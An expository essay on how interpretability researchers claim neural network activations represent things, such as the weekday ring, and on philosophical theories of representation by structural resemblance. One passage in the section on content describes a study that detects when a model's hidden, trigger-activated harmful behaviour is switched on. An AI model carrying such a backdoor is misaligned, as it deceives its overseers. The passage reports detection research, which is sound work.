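# Representation by structural resemblance in neural networks, and its limits under distributed and superposed codes

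## Activations, features and the question of what they represent

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output by passing numbers through layers of simple computing units. People design the layers and the training procedure, but training sets the strengths of the connections, so nobody decides in advance what the numbers inside will stand for. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work this out afterwards. They often write that a network's internal activity represents colours, dates or places, and their reason is often that similarities within the activity mirror similarities among those things.

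The standard example is the days of the week, which Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) call canonical in *Spokes, not a Ring*. If we record the activity of a language model (a network trained to continue text) at the words "Monday", "Tuesday" and so on in a set of sentences, then average the records for each day, the seven averages lie around a ring in calendar order, with Sunday next to Monday. This may seem to show that the model represents the week, and does so by means of the ring.

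For that to be true, three conditions must hold. The points must actually have that order, not just appear to in a plot chosen to show it. The rest of the network must use the arrangement. Something must also make the points represent days, rather than seven English words or the habits of people who write about their week. Some of these conditions can hold without the others. Gupta and colleagues accept the circle, but argue that it contains seven separate states with nothing meaningful in between.

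### Activation vectors and how to compare them

For a given input, each unit has a numerical value called its activation. The activations of all the units in a layer form an activation vector. Language models process text as tokens (a common word such as "Monday" is usually a single token), and every layer has a separate activation vector for each token. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, researchers usually look at the residual stream, a running total to which each layer adds its output.

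Real layers have hundreds or thousands of units, but three are enough for the arithmetic. Here are some invented values:

| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Tuesday | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Saturday | 2 | −2 | 1 |

Each row gives the coordinates of one input, so the three inputs are points in a space with one axis per unit. Activation space is the space of all vectors the layer could produce.

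The inner product of two vectors multiplies matching entries and adds the results. For Monday and Tuesday it is 2×1 + 1×2 + 2×2 = 8. A vector's length is the square root of its inner product with itself, which is 3 for all three days. Cosine similarity divides the inner product by both lengths, so it depends only on direction. It is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Distance is the length of the difference between the two vectors.

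| Pair | Days apart | Inner product | Cosine | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, Tuesday | 1 | 8 | 0.89 | 1.41 |
| Saturday, Monday | 2 | 4 | 0.44 | 3.16 |
| Saturday, Tuesday | 3 | 0 | 0 | 4.24 |

I

n this toy layer, similarity falls steadily as the days get further apart, which is the sort of pattern people have in mind when they say that activity mirrors the calendar. The three measures agree here because the vectors have equal lengths. One identity ties them together:

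$$\|a-b\|^2 = \|a\|^2 + \|b\|^2 - 2\,a\cdot b$$

Cosine and distance can give conflicting results when vectors have unequal lengths. Doubling every entry for Monday leaves its cosine with Tuesday at 0.89 but increases the distance between them from 1.41 to 3.61. Adding 10 to unit 3 for every day leaves all the distances unchanged but puts all three cosines between 0.93 and 1, so the days look nearly identical by cosine. Any claim about mirrored similarities is therefore relative to a measure.

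### Vehicle, content and the word "feature"

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, recommend distinguishing the vehicle of a representation, the internal item that does the representing, from its content, which is what it represents. Philosophers of mind routinely make this distinction. On a road map, the printed lines are vehicles and the roads are contents. In the weekday case, the vehicle might be a single point, a direction or the whole ring. Identifying it would not settle whether the content is a day, a word or the relation of coming one day later.

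Interpretability papers use the word "feature" both for properties of the input and for things inside the network, which blurs the distinction between them. Iwan Williams collected examples in an earlier essay, *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* (2024). Chris Olah and colleagues wrote in 2020 that early layers "contain features like edge or curve detectors", which puts features inside the network. The same paper describes neurons that recognise "dog related features, including heads", where the features are in the picture. Nelson Elhage and colleagues (2022) mostly use the word for properties of the input, but also apply it to directions in activation space.

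The usage has not settled since. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), defines a feature as a geometric structure in activation space whose activation predicts a concept and causally affects its expression. The essay *Or, partly against discussion about generic “features” in mechanistic interpretability* discusses another common definition, in which features are the basic steps of the algorithm that the network runs. The problem with this definition is that a network may not run one uniquely correct algorithm.

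"The network has a month feature" could mean that some inputs mention a month, that some direction in activation space is associated with such inputs, or that the direction represents months. This ambiguity matters because the last claim needs an argument, and using the same word for all three makes this easy to overlook. It is clearer to keep "feature" for the property of the input, such as "mentions a month", and to call the direction that encodes it a feature direction.

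### Probes, sparse autoencoders and steering

Three tools supply most of the evidence about what activation vectors encode.

A linear probe is a linear function that researchers fit to predict a property from activation vectors. In the toy layer, the weights (1, −1, 0) give Monday a score of 1, Tuesday −1 and Saturday 4, so a cutoff of 2.5 picks out the weekend. Accurate predictions show that the information is available in the activations, but as Barez and colleagues stress, later layers may never use it.

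A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small, separate network that learns, without labels, to rebuild activation vectors as sums of directions from a large learned dictionary. Training penalizes it for using many directions at once, so each sum uses only a few. Researchers then infer what each direction encodes from the inputs that activate it.

Steering means changing an activation vector during a run to see how the output changes. A common method is to take the average vector over prompts that a model refuses, subtract the average over prompts that it answers, and add a multiple of the difference to the model's activations. If the model then reliably refuses more often, the direction of that difference has a causal influence on refusing, though adding it may also have other effects.

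Probes and SAEs find directions through the statistics of activity, while steering tests their effects. Neither kind of evidence comes with a content attached.

### Local and distributed codes

All three tools work with directions, where one might have expected them to examine units one by one. The reason goes back to a contrast that Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, drew between two ways of using the same hardware. A local code gives each item a unit of its own. In a distributed code each item is a pattern over many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns of many items. Here are both codes on four units, again with invented values:

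| Item | Local code | Distributed code |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 1 0 0 0 | 1 1 1 0 |
| Gorilla | 0 1 0 0 | 1 1 0 1 |
| Cat | 0 0 1 0 | 0 0 1 1 |

Each unit in the distributed code stands for a set of items, so no single unit means "chimpanzee". The active units together pick out the item that belongs to all their sets.

Hinton and colleagues' own example shows the benefit of a distributed code. Suppose the network learns that chimpanzees like onions by adding 1 to the connection from each active unit to an output for "likes onions". Under the local code, only the chimpanzee unit's connection changes, and the output for gorillas stays at 0. Under the distributed code, the connections become (1, 1, 1, 0), so the output is 3 for chimpanzees, 2 for gorillas and 1 for cats. These outputs are the inner products of each animal's pattern with the chimpanzee pattern. What the network learns about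 one item therefore spreads to the others in proportion to their similarity, without any additional mechanism.

If gorillas then turn out to dislike onions, the network subtracts the gorilla pattern, and the connections become (0, 0, 1, −1). The units that the two apes share no longer contribute, so what the network has learned about onions now depends only on the units that distinguish a chimpanzee from a gorilla. In a code like this, similarity between activation vectors affects what the network does, which is one reason to take measured similarities seriously. Unrelated items with overlapping patterns will also interfere with each other.

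Distributed codes can also be more precise. To record where a dot lies in a space of $k$ dimensions, one could divide the space into small, separate zones with one unit each. Accuracy then grows only with the $k$th root of the number of units. Hinton and colleagues instead use large, overlapping zones, so that each dot activates many units. With $n$ units and zones of radius $r$, accuracy is proportional to $nr^{k-1}$. In six dimensions, doubling the radius makes the code 32 times as accurate, even though each unit locates the dot less precisely. The scheme fails when many dots are present at once, because one can no longer tell from the active units which combination of dots activated them. A similar limit applies to superposition, in which a network encodes more features than it has dimensions.

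Representations in trained networks appear to be distributed. Barez and colleagues describe neurons that respond strongly to several unrelated concepts. In the residual stream, the individual axes are not special, because rotating the whole space and adjusting the connections to match would leave the computation essentially unchanged, so a feature direction there can point anywhere.

### What fixes content

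Even if everyone agrees on the vehicle, such as the point in activation space that the model reaches when it reads "Monday", we still have to explain why that point is about Monday.

An old view holds that a picture represents whatever it looks like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* describes how dissatisfaction with this view helped produce causal theories. One objection is that a sitter resembles her portrait just as it resembles her, yet she does not represent it. Dennis Stampe added the case of identical twins in 1977. A photograph of Judy looks just as much like her twin Trudy, but it is a photograph of Judy because she was in front of the camera.

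According to causal theories, a state represents whatever causes it in the right way. Fred Dretske's 1981 version replaced bare causation with information, in roughly the sense that tree rings carry information about a tree's age. Much interpretability work relies on the same intuition. If a direction is active when the text mentions a month and inactive otherwise, researchers label it "month".

Jerry Fodor named the main difficulty the disjunction problem. Suppose an internal state occurs when a person sees a dog, and also when the person sees a fox in bad light. Intuitively, the state means "dog" and the fox caused a mistake. But both animals cause the state, so a purely causal theory equally supports the reading "dog or fox", on which there was no mistake. A theory of representation has to allow for error. Counting only the causes that operate in normal conditions does not obviously help,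 since the content might then be "dog in good light". It also does not settle whether the state represents the dog or the dog's image on the retina, which lies on the same causal path.

The same problem arises in language models. The "Monday" point correlates with actual Mondays, with what people tend to write about Mondays and with the token itself, so correlation alone can't show which of these it represents. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) on a model with a hidden harmful behaviour that a trigger in the prompt switches on. MacDiarmid and colleagues took the model's average activity for "yes" after questions such as whether it was doing something dangerous, and subtracted the average for "no" to get a direction. This direction separated triggered from untriggered prompts almost perfectly, with a score above 99% where chance is 50%. But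 they suspect that the two groups of activation vectors lie so far apart that many directions would separate them. The direction is therefore useful for detecting when the behaviour has been triggered, but its success is weak evidence that it represents danger.

One speaker in the online dialogue *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* complains that most interpretability work does not deal with this difficulty. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) extend the point from single states to whole patterns of similarity. They criticise the Platonic representation hypothesis, which proposes that large models come to organise their inputs alike because they all approximate one underlying reality. They argue that even when two models have matching tables of similarities, the match does not determine what any state in either model represents.

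Theories based on function can explain how a representation can be wrong. On Ruth Millikan's account, a state represents what it has the function of tracking, and it gets that function from the history that explains why such states exist. If the dog state exists because it helped animals deal with dogs, it is in error when a fox triggers it. The standard objection is Donald Davidson's Swampman, an exact copy of a living person assembled by chance when lightning strikes a swamp. The copy has no history, so on this account its thoughts would be about nothing. Nicholas Shea accepts that result for the copy's first moments, but allows learning and feedback, as well as evolution, to supply functions. Neural networks did not evolve, but on this view they could get functions from their training. However, the training objective alone does not determine whether a model trained to predict text benefits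 from tracking days or only from tracking how people use the names of days.

Structural theories return to a more careful version of likeness. Robert Cummins, and later Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie, proposed that internal items get their content from a structural correspondence, a mapping from the relations among them to relations among the things represented. This suits the weekday ring because the order of the points then helps fix what they mean. But structural correspondence alone has the same problem as likeness did with the twins. The seven notes of a major scale also form a cycle, and a ring of seven points resembles that cycle as well as it resembles the week. Shea addresses this by adding a condition about function, that a correspondence fixes content only if it helps to explain why the system succeeds at its task.

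## What it is for one structure to match another

A ring of activation vectors shares few properties with a week. Nothing in the network lasts a day, and Monday and Tuesday have no angle between them. A portrait resembles its sitter by sharing visible properties, such as the shape of the nose, so if the ring resembles the week, it must do so in some other way.

### From shared properties to shared relations

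Philosophers call the sharing of properties first-order resemblance. It explains how scale models and many paintings represent things, but a brain state or a list of numbers in a network can represent a red ball without being red or round. Second-order resemblance requires only that the relations among the representations match the relations among the things they represent. The height of a mercury column does not share heat's properties, but taller columns correspond to higher temperatures.

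Roger Shepard championed this idea in psychology around 1970. *The Allegory of Isomorphism* (Isaac 2019) describes the best-known experiment. Shepard and Metzler showed people pairs of pictures and asked whether both showed the same three-dimensional object in different orientations. Response time grew linearly with the angle between the orientations. Shepard concluded that people run through a sequence of internal states that corresponds to turning the object, so that time in the sequence matches angle in space. He called this a second-order isomorphism because it concerns the pattern of changes rather than the look of any one state. The experiment needed no theory of what the states were, much as researchers can measure similarities in a trained network without knowing how it computes.

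Shared structure lets us study one thing to learn about another, as when a doctor examines an X-ray to draw conclusions about bones. Swoyer (1991), in *Structural representation and surrogative reasoning*, called this surrogative reasoning. Cummins went further in 1996, holding that a representation's form determines its content, however the system uses it (Simms, 2004, *Form and Content in Mental Representation*). O'Brien and Opie held that how the system uses a representation helps determine its content.

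Iwan Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, applies the idea to language models. He stresses that the two structures must share a pattern of relations, but the relations themselves can differ. For example, distance between activation vectors inside the model might correspond to difference in colour or order in time outside it.

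### Shea's definition

Shea gave an exact definition of structural correspondence in 2018, which Artiga, in *Understanding Structural Representations*, restates. Let $V$ be a relation among some vehicles $v_1, \dots, v_m$, and let $H$ be a relation among some items $x_1, \dots, x_n$ in the world. There is a structural correspondence between $V$ and $H$ if and only if some function $f$ assigns an item to every vehicle in such a way that, for all $i$ and $j$,

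$$V(v_i, v_j) \leftrightarrow H(f(v_i), f(v_j))$$

In words, $V$ holds between two vehicles exactly when $H$ holds between the items assigned to them.

The mathematician Max Newman gave a good example of this in 1928. We draw a dot for each person in a group and join two dots with a line whenever the two people know each other. "Joined by a line" is then $V$ and "acquainted" is $H$. If A knows B, B knows C, C knows D and D knows A, while the other two pairs are strangers, the drawing is a ring of four dots, and Newman says that the group itself has a cyclical structure. The group has this structure wherever its members stand, just as the days of the week form a cycle without being arranged in a circle.

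The arrow in the definition has to run both ways. If we required only that $H$ hold whenever $V$ does, vehicles with little or no structure would pass. Seven points of which only two were neighbours would match the week, as long as those two were mapped to Monday and Tuesday, and seven points with no neighbours would match anything. Mathematicians often use the one-way condition when they speak of a homomorphism, so it helps to check which condition an author means.

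The function $f$ assigns each vehicle exactly one item, but two vehicles may share an item. A language model might have separate points for "Monday" and "Mon.", and $f$ would map both to the day Monday. If those two points count as neighbours, $H$ has to hold between Monday and itself. It does if $H$ is "is at most a day away from", but not if $H$ is "is the day before or after", so a small change in $H$ can determine whether the structures match.

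It makes no sense to ask whether two collections match before someone has named the relations. Isaac points out that some logicians treat the question as undefined until someone has specified at least how many relations there are and how many things each one relates.

### Grades of match

"Mirrors" can mean several things, some much more demanding than others. From weakest to strongest:

| Grade | What the mapping preserves | Weekday case |
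|---|---|---|
| Homomorphism | The chosen relation, though vehicles may share an item | "Monday" and "Mon." both go to Monday |
| Isomorphism | The chosen relation, with one vehicle for every item | Seven points, seven days, neighbours to neighbours |
| Same topology | Nearness throughout a continuous range, with no cuts or joins | Every moment of the week has a place on an unbroken loop |
| Same distances up to scale | All distances, multiplied by one constant | Points two days apart are exactly twice as far apart as neighbours |

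The ranking is rough, because the strength of an isomorphism depends on the relation it preserves. Isaac compares the whole numbers with the fractions. One can pair them off with none left over, so they match as collections. But their orders do not match, because there is always another fraction between any two fractions, while there is no whole number between 2 and 3.

Topology matters once the items form a continuum. One can pair every point on a circle of hues with a point on a straight line, one to one, but only by cutting the circle somewhere, so that two nearly identical reds end up far apart. A mapping that preserves topology makes no such cuts. The dispute over the weekdays is about whether their ring reaches this third grade. If Gupta and colleagues are right that nothing meaningful lies between the seven points, it reaches only the second.

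Matching distances is harder still, and for the week it is impossible if "distance" means straight-line distance in activation space. Monday to Tuesday is one day, Tuesday to Wednesday is one day, and Monday to Wednesday is two. Three points with distances 1, 1 and 2 must lie on a straight line. The same is true of every run of three days, so all seven points would lie on one line, and Sunday would be six steps from Monday instead of one. On an evenly spaced ring, the straight-line distances between days one, two and three apart are in the ratio 1 : 1.80 : 2.25, which preserves their order but not their proportions. If we measure along the ring instead, the ratio is exactly 1 : 2 : 3. So whether the ring matches the week's distances depends on how we measure distance in the network.

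The grade also limits what anyone can work out from the vehicles. Isaac contrasts the map of the London Underground, which preserves connections and the colours of the lines, with a topographic map, which also preserves distances and heights. A reader can count stops on the Underground map but can't reliably plan a walk with it. Similarly, if the weekday points were in order but unevenly spaced, a rule that moves to the next point would still find tomorrow, but a rule that moves a fixed distance along the ring would sometimes miss.

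Measured matches are approximate. Williams describes how Abdou and colleagues (2021) compared a space of perceived colours with the activity that colour words produce in three language models. They found a statistically significant but modest correspondence. Shea's definition, taken literally, allows only a full match or none, so a result like this needs a measure of how close the match is.

### Why some match always exists

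Bertrand Russell argued in 1927 that we can know only the structure of the unperceived world. Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, replied that this would be hardly any knowledge, because any collection of things can have any structure if there are enough of them.

For the proof, let $f$ be any one-to-one pairing between the vehicles and the items, and let $V$ be the relation that holds between $v_i$ and $v_j$ whenever $H$ holds between $f(v_i)$ and $f(v_j)$. Shea's condition is then true by definition.

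Suppose, for instance, that we have activation vectors for seven fruits. We can pair each fruit with a different day of the week, in any order, and call two fruit vectors "linked" if their days are next to each other. Linked fruits then correspond perfectly to neighbouring days, whatever the activations are. The match requires only that there are as many fruits as days.

Isaac recounts a similar argument from 1988, in which Hilary Putnam claimed that every physical system runs every simple program. Putnam divided the system's continuous behaviour into stretches and labelled each one with whichever state of the program should come next. Artiga cites Nelson Goodman, who wrote about pictures, for the point that structural matches are easy to find among things that represent nothing. Williams concludes that if a structural match were enough for representation, every structure would be a representation,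 and what it represented would be hopelessly indeterminate.

### Choosing the relation first

Newman argued that Russell could not escape the problem by dismissing "linked" as a mere list of pairs with a name attached. He called a relation fictitious if its only property is that it holds between the things it holds between, and he thought that banning such relations would not be enough. Suppose we want a relation that joins one event to each of three others, but none of those three to one another. If we name the first event $a$ and the others $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, then "has a name from a different alphabet" is such a relation. It is trivial, but by Newman's definition it is real. Russell would therefore have had to exclude trivial relations as well as fictitious ones, and Newman saw no basis for doing that when we know nothing about the relations except where they hold. Russell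 granted the point in a letter.

Later replies try to supply the missing basis. David Lewis held that some relations are natural, meaning that they reflect real divisions in the world, and that only these are eligible. Isaac prefers the weaker requirement that investigators choose the candidate relations before they look for a match. For example, the fractions can be reordered to match the usual order of the whole numbers, but this doesn't show whether the two match in their usual orders. Similarly, when David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel studied what cells in a cat's visual cortex respond to, they had to find the answer among features of the scene that reached those cells through the eye, rather than stipulate it. They tried spots of light without success, but a cell fired when they accidentally moved a line across the cat's view while inserting a slide into the projector.

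Researchers who study neural networks are much better placed than Russell was, because they can inspect both of the structures being compared. They can also give a causal reason to prefer some internal relations to others. A unit in the next layer adds up the activations it receives, each multiplied by a weight, so its input is an inner product. Inner products, angles and distances can therefore affect what the network does next, unlike membership of a list that a researcher has drawn up.

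Requiring the relations to be natural does not solve the problem by itself, because a researcher can still use natural relations to impose a structure. If a layer with hundreds of units represents the seven fruits, and no fruit's vector is a weighted sum of the others, then for any seven positions on a plane, some linear function sends the vectors to those positions. One such function arranges the fruits in a ring in alphabetical order, and others arrange them in any other order. Distance on the plane is a natural relation, but the ring comes from the researcher's choice of function. One common precaution is to choose the plane by a rule that ignores the labels, such as principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the points vary most. Another is to fit the function on six days of the week and check where it places the seventh.

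Even when the relations on both sides are real physical ones, an organism may not use the match between them. Artiga describes a cell in the ear of a nocturnal cricket that is on when there is ultrasound from a hunting bat and off when there is not. In his illustration, the cell fires 50 times as fast when on as when off, and the bat's call is 20,000 times higher in frequency than background noise. So "50 times faster" among the cell's states corresponds to "20,000 times higher" among the sounds. But the cricket escapes by responding to the "on" state and does not use the comparison between the two firing rates. Shea's further condition about function is meant to exclude such cases.

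### Seven points and seven days

Suppose someone has taken all these precautions and found seven activation vectors, labelled P1 to P7 in order around an evenly spaced ring. There are 7! = 5,040 ways to pair the points with the days of the week. If the internal relation is "next to on the ring" and the external one is "next to in the week", how many of these pairings satisfy Shea's definition?

We can pair P1 with any of the seven days. P2 must then get the day before or after P1's, and that choice determines the day for every other point. This gives 7 × 2 = 14 pairings, seven rotations and the mirror image of each.

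| Pairing | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | P5 | P6 | P7 | Preserves neighbours? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting order | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun | Yes |
| Rotated by two | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun | Mon | Tue | Yes |
| Mirrored | Mon | Sun | Sat | Fri | Thu | Wed | Tue | Yes |
| First two swapped | Tue | Mon | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun | No |

The last pairing fails because P2 and P3 are neighbours but Monday and Wednesday are not. The same mismatch occurs with P7 and P1.

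A random arrangement would put the days in calendar order only 14 times in 5,040, or once in 360. So if we know from the inputs which vector belongs to which day, finding the vectors in that order is informative. This answers Newman's objection for the weekday ring. He could always get a match by redefining the relation, but most arrangements fail to match when the relation and the labels are both fixed in advance.

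Without the labels, the ring does not determine which point corresponds to which day, because each point is paired with each day in two of the fourteen pairings. It also does not determine the direction of time. Requiring the pairing to preserve the relation "one day later" would rule out the mirror images and leave seven pairings, but this needs an internal relation that also has a direction, such as a step that the network itself carries out from each point to the next. "Clockwise" is not such a relation, because whether a ring in a space with many dimensions runs clockwise or anticlockwise depends on the side from which one views it.

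Even requiring every distance to match rules out none of the fourteen pairings, because rotating or reflecting an evenly spaced ring leaves all its distances unchanged. There are multiple pairings because the week is symmetric. Whenever one pairing preserves a structure, there are as many such pairings as there are ways of mapping the structure onto itself that preserve its relations.

Irregular structures have fewer of these symmetries. The road distances between a dozen European cities are so uneven that only one pairing of cities with dots on a blank map would preserve them, so someone with a table of the distances could label the map. Similarly, if we space twelve points around a ring according to the lengths of the months, February's 28 days rule out every rotation. The order of 30-day and 31-day months differs on either side of February, which rules out every reflection.

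Uneven spacing can help identify which point on the ring stands for which weekday, but only if we change what we take the ring to match. Suppose the vectors for Saturday and Sunday lie closer together than any other neighbours, and the other gaps are equal. If we look for a domain with the same gaps, only two pairings are possible, the correct one and one that swaps Saturday with Sunday, Friday with Monday, and Thursday with Tuesday. One more irregularity could rule out the second. But the calendar has no short gap at the weekend. A structure that does have one would be something like the week as people live it or write about it, in which Saturday and Sunday have much in common.

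The alternative is to rely on causes. If the input "Monday" puts the network at P1, that link rules out all but two of the fourteen pairings. A second link, from "Tuesday" to P2, rules out the mirror image, and the ring then determines the points for the other five days. Without the ring, it would take six links, with the seventh day following by elimination. Links to outputs can also rule out pairings, for example if the network reliably produces "Tuesday" when it is at P1 and the text asks for the next day. This need for causal links as well as structure counts against Cummins's view that form alone determines content, at least for forms as symmetrical as this one. Simms likewise argues that keeping track of particular individuals is the role of representations that do not resemble what they represent. In a language model that handles only text, however, the links run to and from the words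 "Monday" and "Tuesday", so they directly determine only which point goes with which word.

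## What must be added to a match before it counts as representation

Suppose the seven weekday points lie on a ring in calendar order, and causal links settle which point goes with which day. Later layers might still react to each point separately, in which case the ring would explain none of the network's answers. Nearly all philosophers who ground representation in structure therefore also require the system to use, or "exploit", the match.

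One motive for adding a condition is the worry that people apply the word "representation" too freely. Ramsey (2007), in *Demands on a representational theory*, complained that it had come to mean little more than an inner state that plays some causal role. Even a purely mechanical theory of the mind would posit internal states that respond to particular inputs, so if that were enough for representation, almost any conceivable theory of the mind would include it. Morgan (2013), in *Representations gone mental*, illustrates Ramsey's demand with a physiologist who says that kidneys use representations to filter blood. We would want to know what the word adds to an explanation in terms of nephrons and hormones. For Ramsey, a representation has to be about something and be capable of being wrong, and its content has to matter to what it causes.

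Ramsey thought that internal models met this standard, but not states that merely respond reliably to something. He found mostly such states in theories based on neural networks. Shagrir (2012), in *Structural Representations and the Brain*, disagreed about these newer theories, arguing from computational work on eye movements that they posit structural representations too.

### Maps and place cells

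The model for using a match is a person reading a map. Artiga points out that someone travelling from Paris to Berlin needs more than a dot for each city. The traveller works out the distances and connections between the cities from those between the dots, so misplaced dots would lead to worse journeys. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017), in *Structural representations*, call this kind of similarity a "fuel of success".

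*Neural representations unobserved* (Facchin, 2023) sets out four conditions for representation that Gładziejewski drew from the comparison with maps. The vehicle must be structurally similar to its target. The similarity must guide action, so that a closer match makes success more likely. The similarity must also be able to guide action while the target is not affecting the vehicle, as when someone in Buenos Aires uses a map to plan a trip around Tokyo. Finally, the user must be able to detect errors, for example by noticing that the map keeps leading to the wrong place.

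The standard biological case is the rat hippocampus. In 1971 John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky described cells there, now called place cells, that fire mainly when the animal is in one part of its surroundings. Cells for nearby places tend to activate each other, so co-activation is the relation that matches distance. The tissue itself is not laid out like a map, since according to Artiga, two neighbouring cells are no more likely than any other two to stand for neighbouring places.

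Recordings also show that before a rat runs along a path, its place cells can fire in the order in which the rat will pass the locations where they normally fire. Shea suggests that rats may choose the shortest route by selecting the shortest firing sequence, and Williams cites several models of route planning that work similarly. If this is right, a rat whose co-activations matched distances badly would choose worse routes. The sequences are well documented, but it is still a hypothesis that rats compare them to choose a route, and Artiga adopts it for the sake of argument.

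### Five definitions of use

Artiga distinguishes five definitions of structural representation, each stricter than the one before. Each example below meets the definition it illustrates and all earlier ones, but not the next.

| What the definition requires | Example |
|---|---|
| The match explains how the system uses the vehicles | A cricket's ear cell that detects bats |
| The system also uses the relations between vehicles | A bee's learned link between a colour and nectar |
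| Some component is sensitive to those relations | Neurons that fire in step for features of one object |
| The system performs various mathematical operations on the vehicles | An insect that finds its way back by comparing views |
| The system can do this offline, without current input from the target | Place cells used to plan a route |

The cricket's cell meets the loosest definition, because the cell switches on for ultrasound and this explains how the cricket escapes from bats. Artiga tests whether the cricket also uses the relation between "on" and "off", with a method borrowed from Gładziejewski and Miłkowski and from Shea. The method is to strengthen or weaken the match between the relations, keep everything else the same, and see whether success changes. Artiga imagines injecting crickets with a substance that makes the cell fire 100 times as fast when on as when off, instead of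 50 times. The crickets would escape just as often, as long as the cell still switched on for the same sounds. They therefore do not use the ratio, and the cell fails the second definition.

Detectors with many states can also fail to represent by structural resemblance. A light-sensitive cell that changes its firing rate with brightness may look more like a map, because the order of the rates matches the order of the intensities. But a list pairing each rate with an intensity and an effect would fully explain how the cell works. We could reassign the rates at will, and the cell would do its job as long as each rate went with the right intensity and effect.

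The same distinction applies to the weekday ring. Two toy networks could have the same evenly spaced ring and the same task, which is to name the day after the input day. One has seven rules, such as "at the Monday point, output Tuesday". The other has a single rule, which is to rotate the vector by a seventh of a circle and output the day at that point. Both get all seven answers right, and the similarities among their activation vectors are the same.

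If the Tuesday and Wednesday points swap positions and each keeps its links to inputs, outputs and rules, the order around the ring becomes Monday, Wednesday, Tuesday, Thursday and so on.

| Input | Correct answer | Seven rules | Single rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Tuesday | Tuesday | Wednesday |
| Tuesday | Wednesday | Wednesday | Thursday |
| Wednesday | Thursday | Thursday | Tuesday |
| Thursday to Sunday | The next day | All correct | All correct |

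The first network still gets seven out of seven, while the second drops to four. If the days were in random order, the second would average about 1.2 correct answers (7 × 1/6), and the first would still get all seven. Only the second network has an exploited correspondence, one that helps explain its success, and we could not have identified that network by measuring the original ring. Similarly, Artiga argues that philosophers who claim trained networks match the structure of their tasks still have to show that a network does worse when the match between relations weakens and the other correspondences stay in place.

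Using relations does not require much sophistication. Bees, for example, learn to associate a colour with nectar. Artiga imagines a child who paints all the flowers in a garden pink. Bees that learn to look for pink there will not reliably find nectar once the paint is gone, whereas bees that learned to look for yellow in a field of sunflowers will do well. The mechanism may consist of just two connected detectors, but its success depends on whether the link between them matches a lasting link between colour and nectar in the world.

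Shea's account is stricter, because it requires some component to be sensitive to the relation itself. The bee probably has nothing that responds to the strength of its own learned link. Artiga's example of a system with such a component comes from a proposed solution to the binding problem, the problem of how the brain keeps track of which features belong to the same object. On this hypothesis, the cells for "yellow" and "round" fire in synchrony when one object is both. Andreas Kreiter and Wolf Singer (1996) found that two cells in the visual cortex of an awake macaque fired in synchrony when a single bar crossed the areas to which both responded, but not when two separate bars did. Another cell that fires only when its inputs arrive together would be sensitive to the relation.

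In this example, the relation only indicates that two features belong to one object, whereas a system with a rich structure performs different mathematical operations on its vehicles. Some insects, for instance, seem to store a view of the landmarks near a food source and later move in whatever direction reduces the difference between that view and the current one. Models of how bees compute this difference involve averaging and subtracting vectors. A rat can also use its place cells offline, to rehearse a route before taking it.

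The cricket's cell meets none of these further requirements. Nothing in the mechanism compares the cell's "on" and "off" states or does arithmetic with them, and the cricket does not activate the cell when there is no sound to rehearse an escape.

### Detectors and Artiga's dilemma

Defenders of structural representation usually want to distinguish maps from mere detectors such as thermostats. Morgan argues that the distinction disappears once we spell out both notions. Nirshberg and Shapiro hold that the two differ only in degree, and Facchin (2021) argues that detectors can be structural representations.

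A thermometer illustrates their case. The order of its mercury levels matches the order of temperatures, and people who rely on it do better when the match is closer, so the match also guides action. Morgan adds that structural representations occur even in plants. He thinks people see a difference only because they confuse structural representations with the mental models we use in memory and imagination.

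Artiga thinks the two sides are probably arguing about different definitions. The critics are right about the loosest of his definitions, but structuralists probably have a stricter one in mind. He then presents the structuralists with a dilemma. If they choose a loose definition, it will include detectors, or pairs of connected detectors like the bee's. If they choose a strict one, the added conditions alone may explain why something counts as a representation. Both a detector and a rat planning a route rely on a structural match, but only the rat uses it offline. We already have reason to think that standing in for absent things is characteristic of representation, so offline use seems to explain the rat's special status better than the match does.

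The added conditions also do not always occur together. For example, an animal's internal clock can keep time for days without light, so it is a detector that works offline. Artiga therefore doubts that the strict definitions pick out a natural kind.

One could reply that the rat and the cricket do not rely on a match in the same sense. The cricket needs only the right state for each condition, whereas the rat also needs the right relations between states, and its offline planning would be useless if those relations were wrong. The bee is still a problem for this reply because it also uses a relation. But Artiga's dilemma is about whether exploiting a match is what makes something a clear case of representation. He accepts that matches can help explain success, so the dilemma does not affect the difference between the two toy networks.

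Facchin has since changed his mind about detectors and now argues that they match their targets essentially in timing, since a detector's states must follow one another as the target's states do. Offline use breaks that match, yet it makes the animal more successful. He concludes that no detector can meet Gładziejewski's conditions, which require it to guide action through its match and to do so offline. This argument seems too quick, because a detector may also match its target in other ways. If an animal could rehearse a rise in temperature, the order of its internal states could still match the order of the temperatures, whatever the timing.

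### Two structuralist replies

Mamak and Miłkowski (2025), in *Meaning from matching*, keep most of Gładziejewski's conditions but do not require offline use, because perception can represent things that are affecting the senses at the time. They emphasise error detection instead, holding that a vehicle is a structural representation only if the system can check it for consistency with other vehicles. Amphibians in general do not seem to notice any inconsistency in the signals from their tongues when they eat a dummy instead of a bug, so their bug detectors may not represent anything. By this standard, the cricket's cell would count as a representation only if the cricket could register a false alarm. Mamak and Miłkowski accept that similarity is not enough by itself, so Artiga could still reply that the checking, rather than the similarity, makes something a representation.

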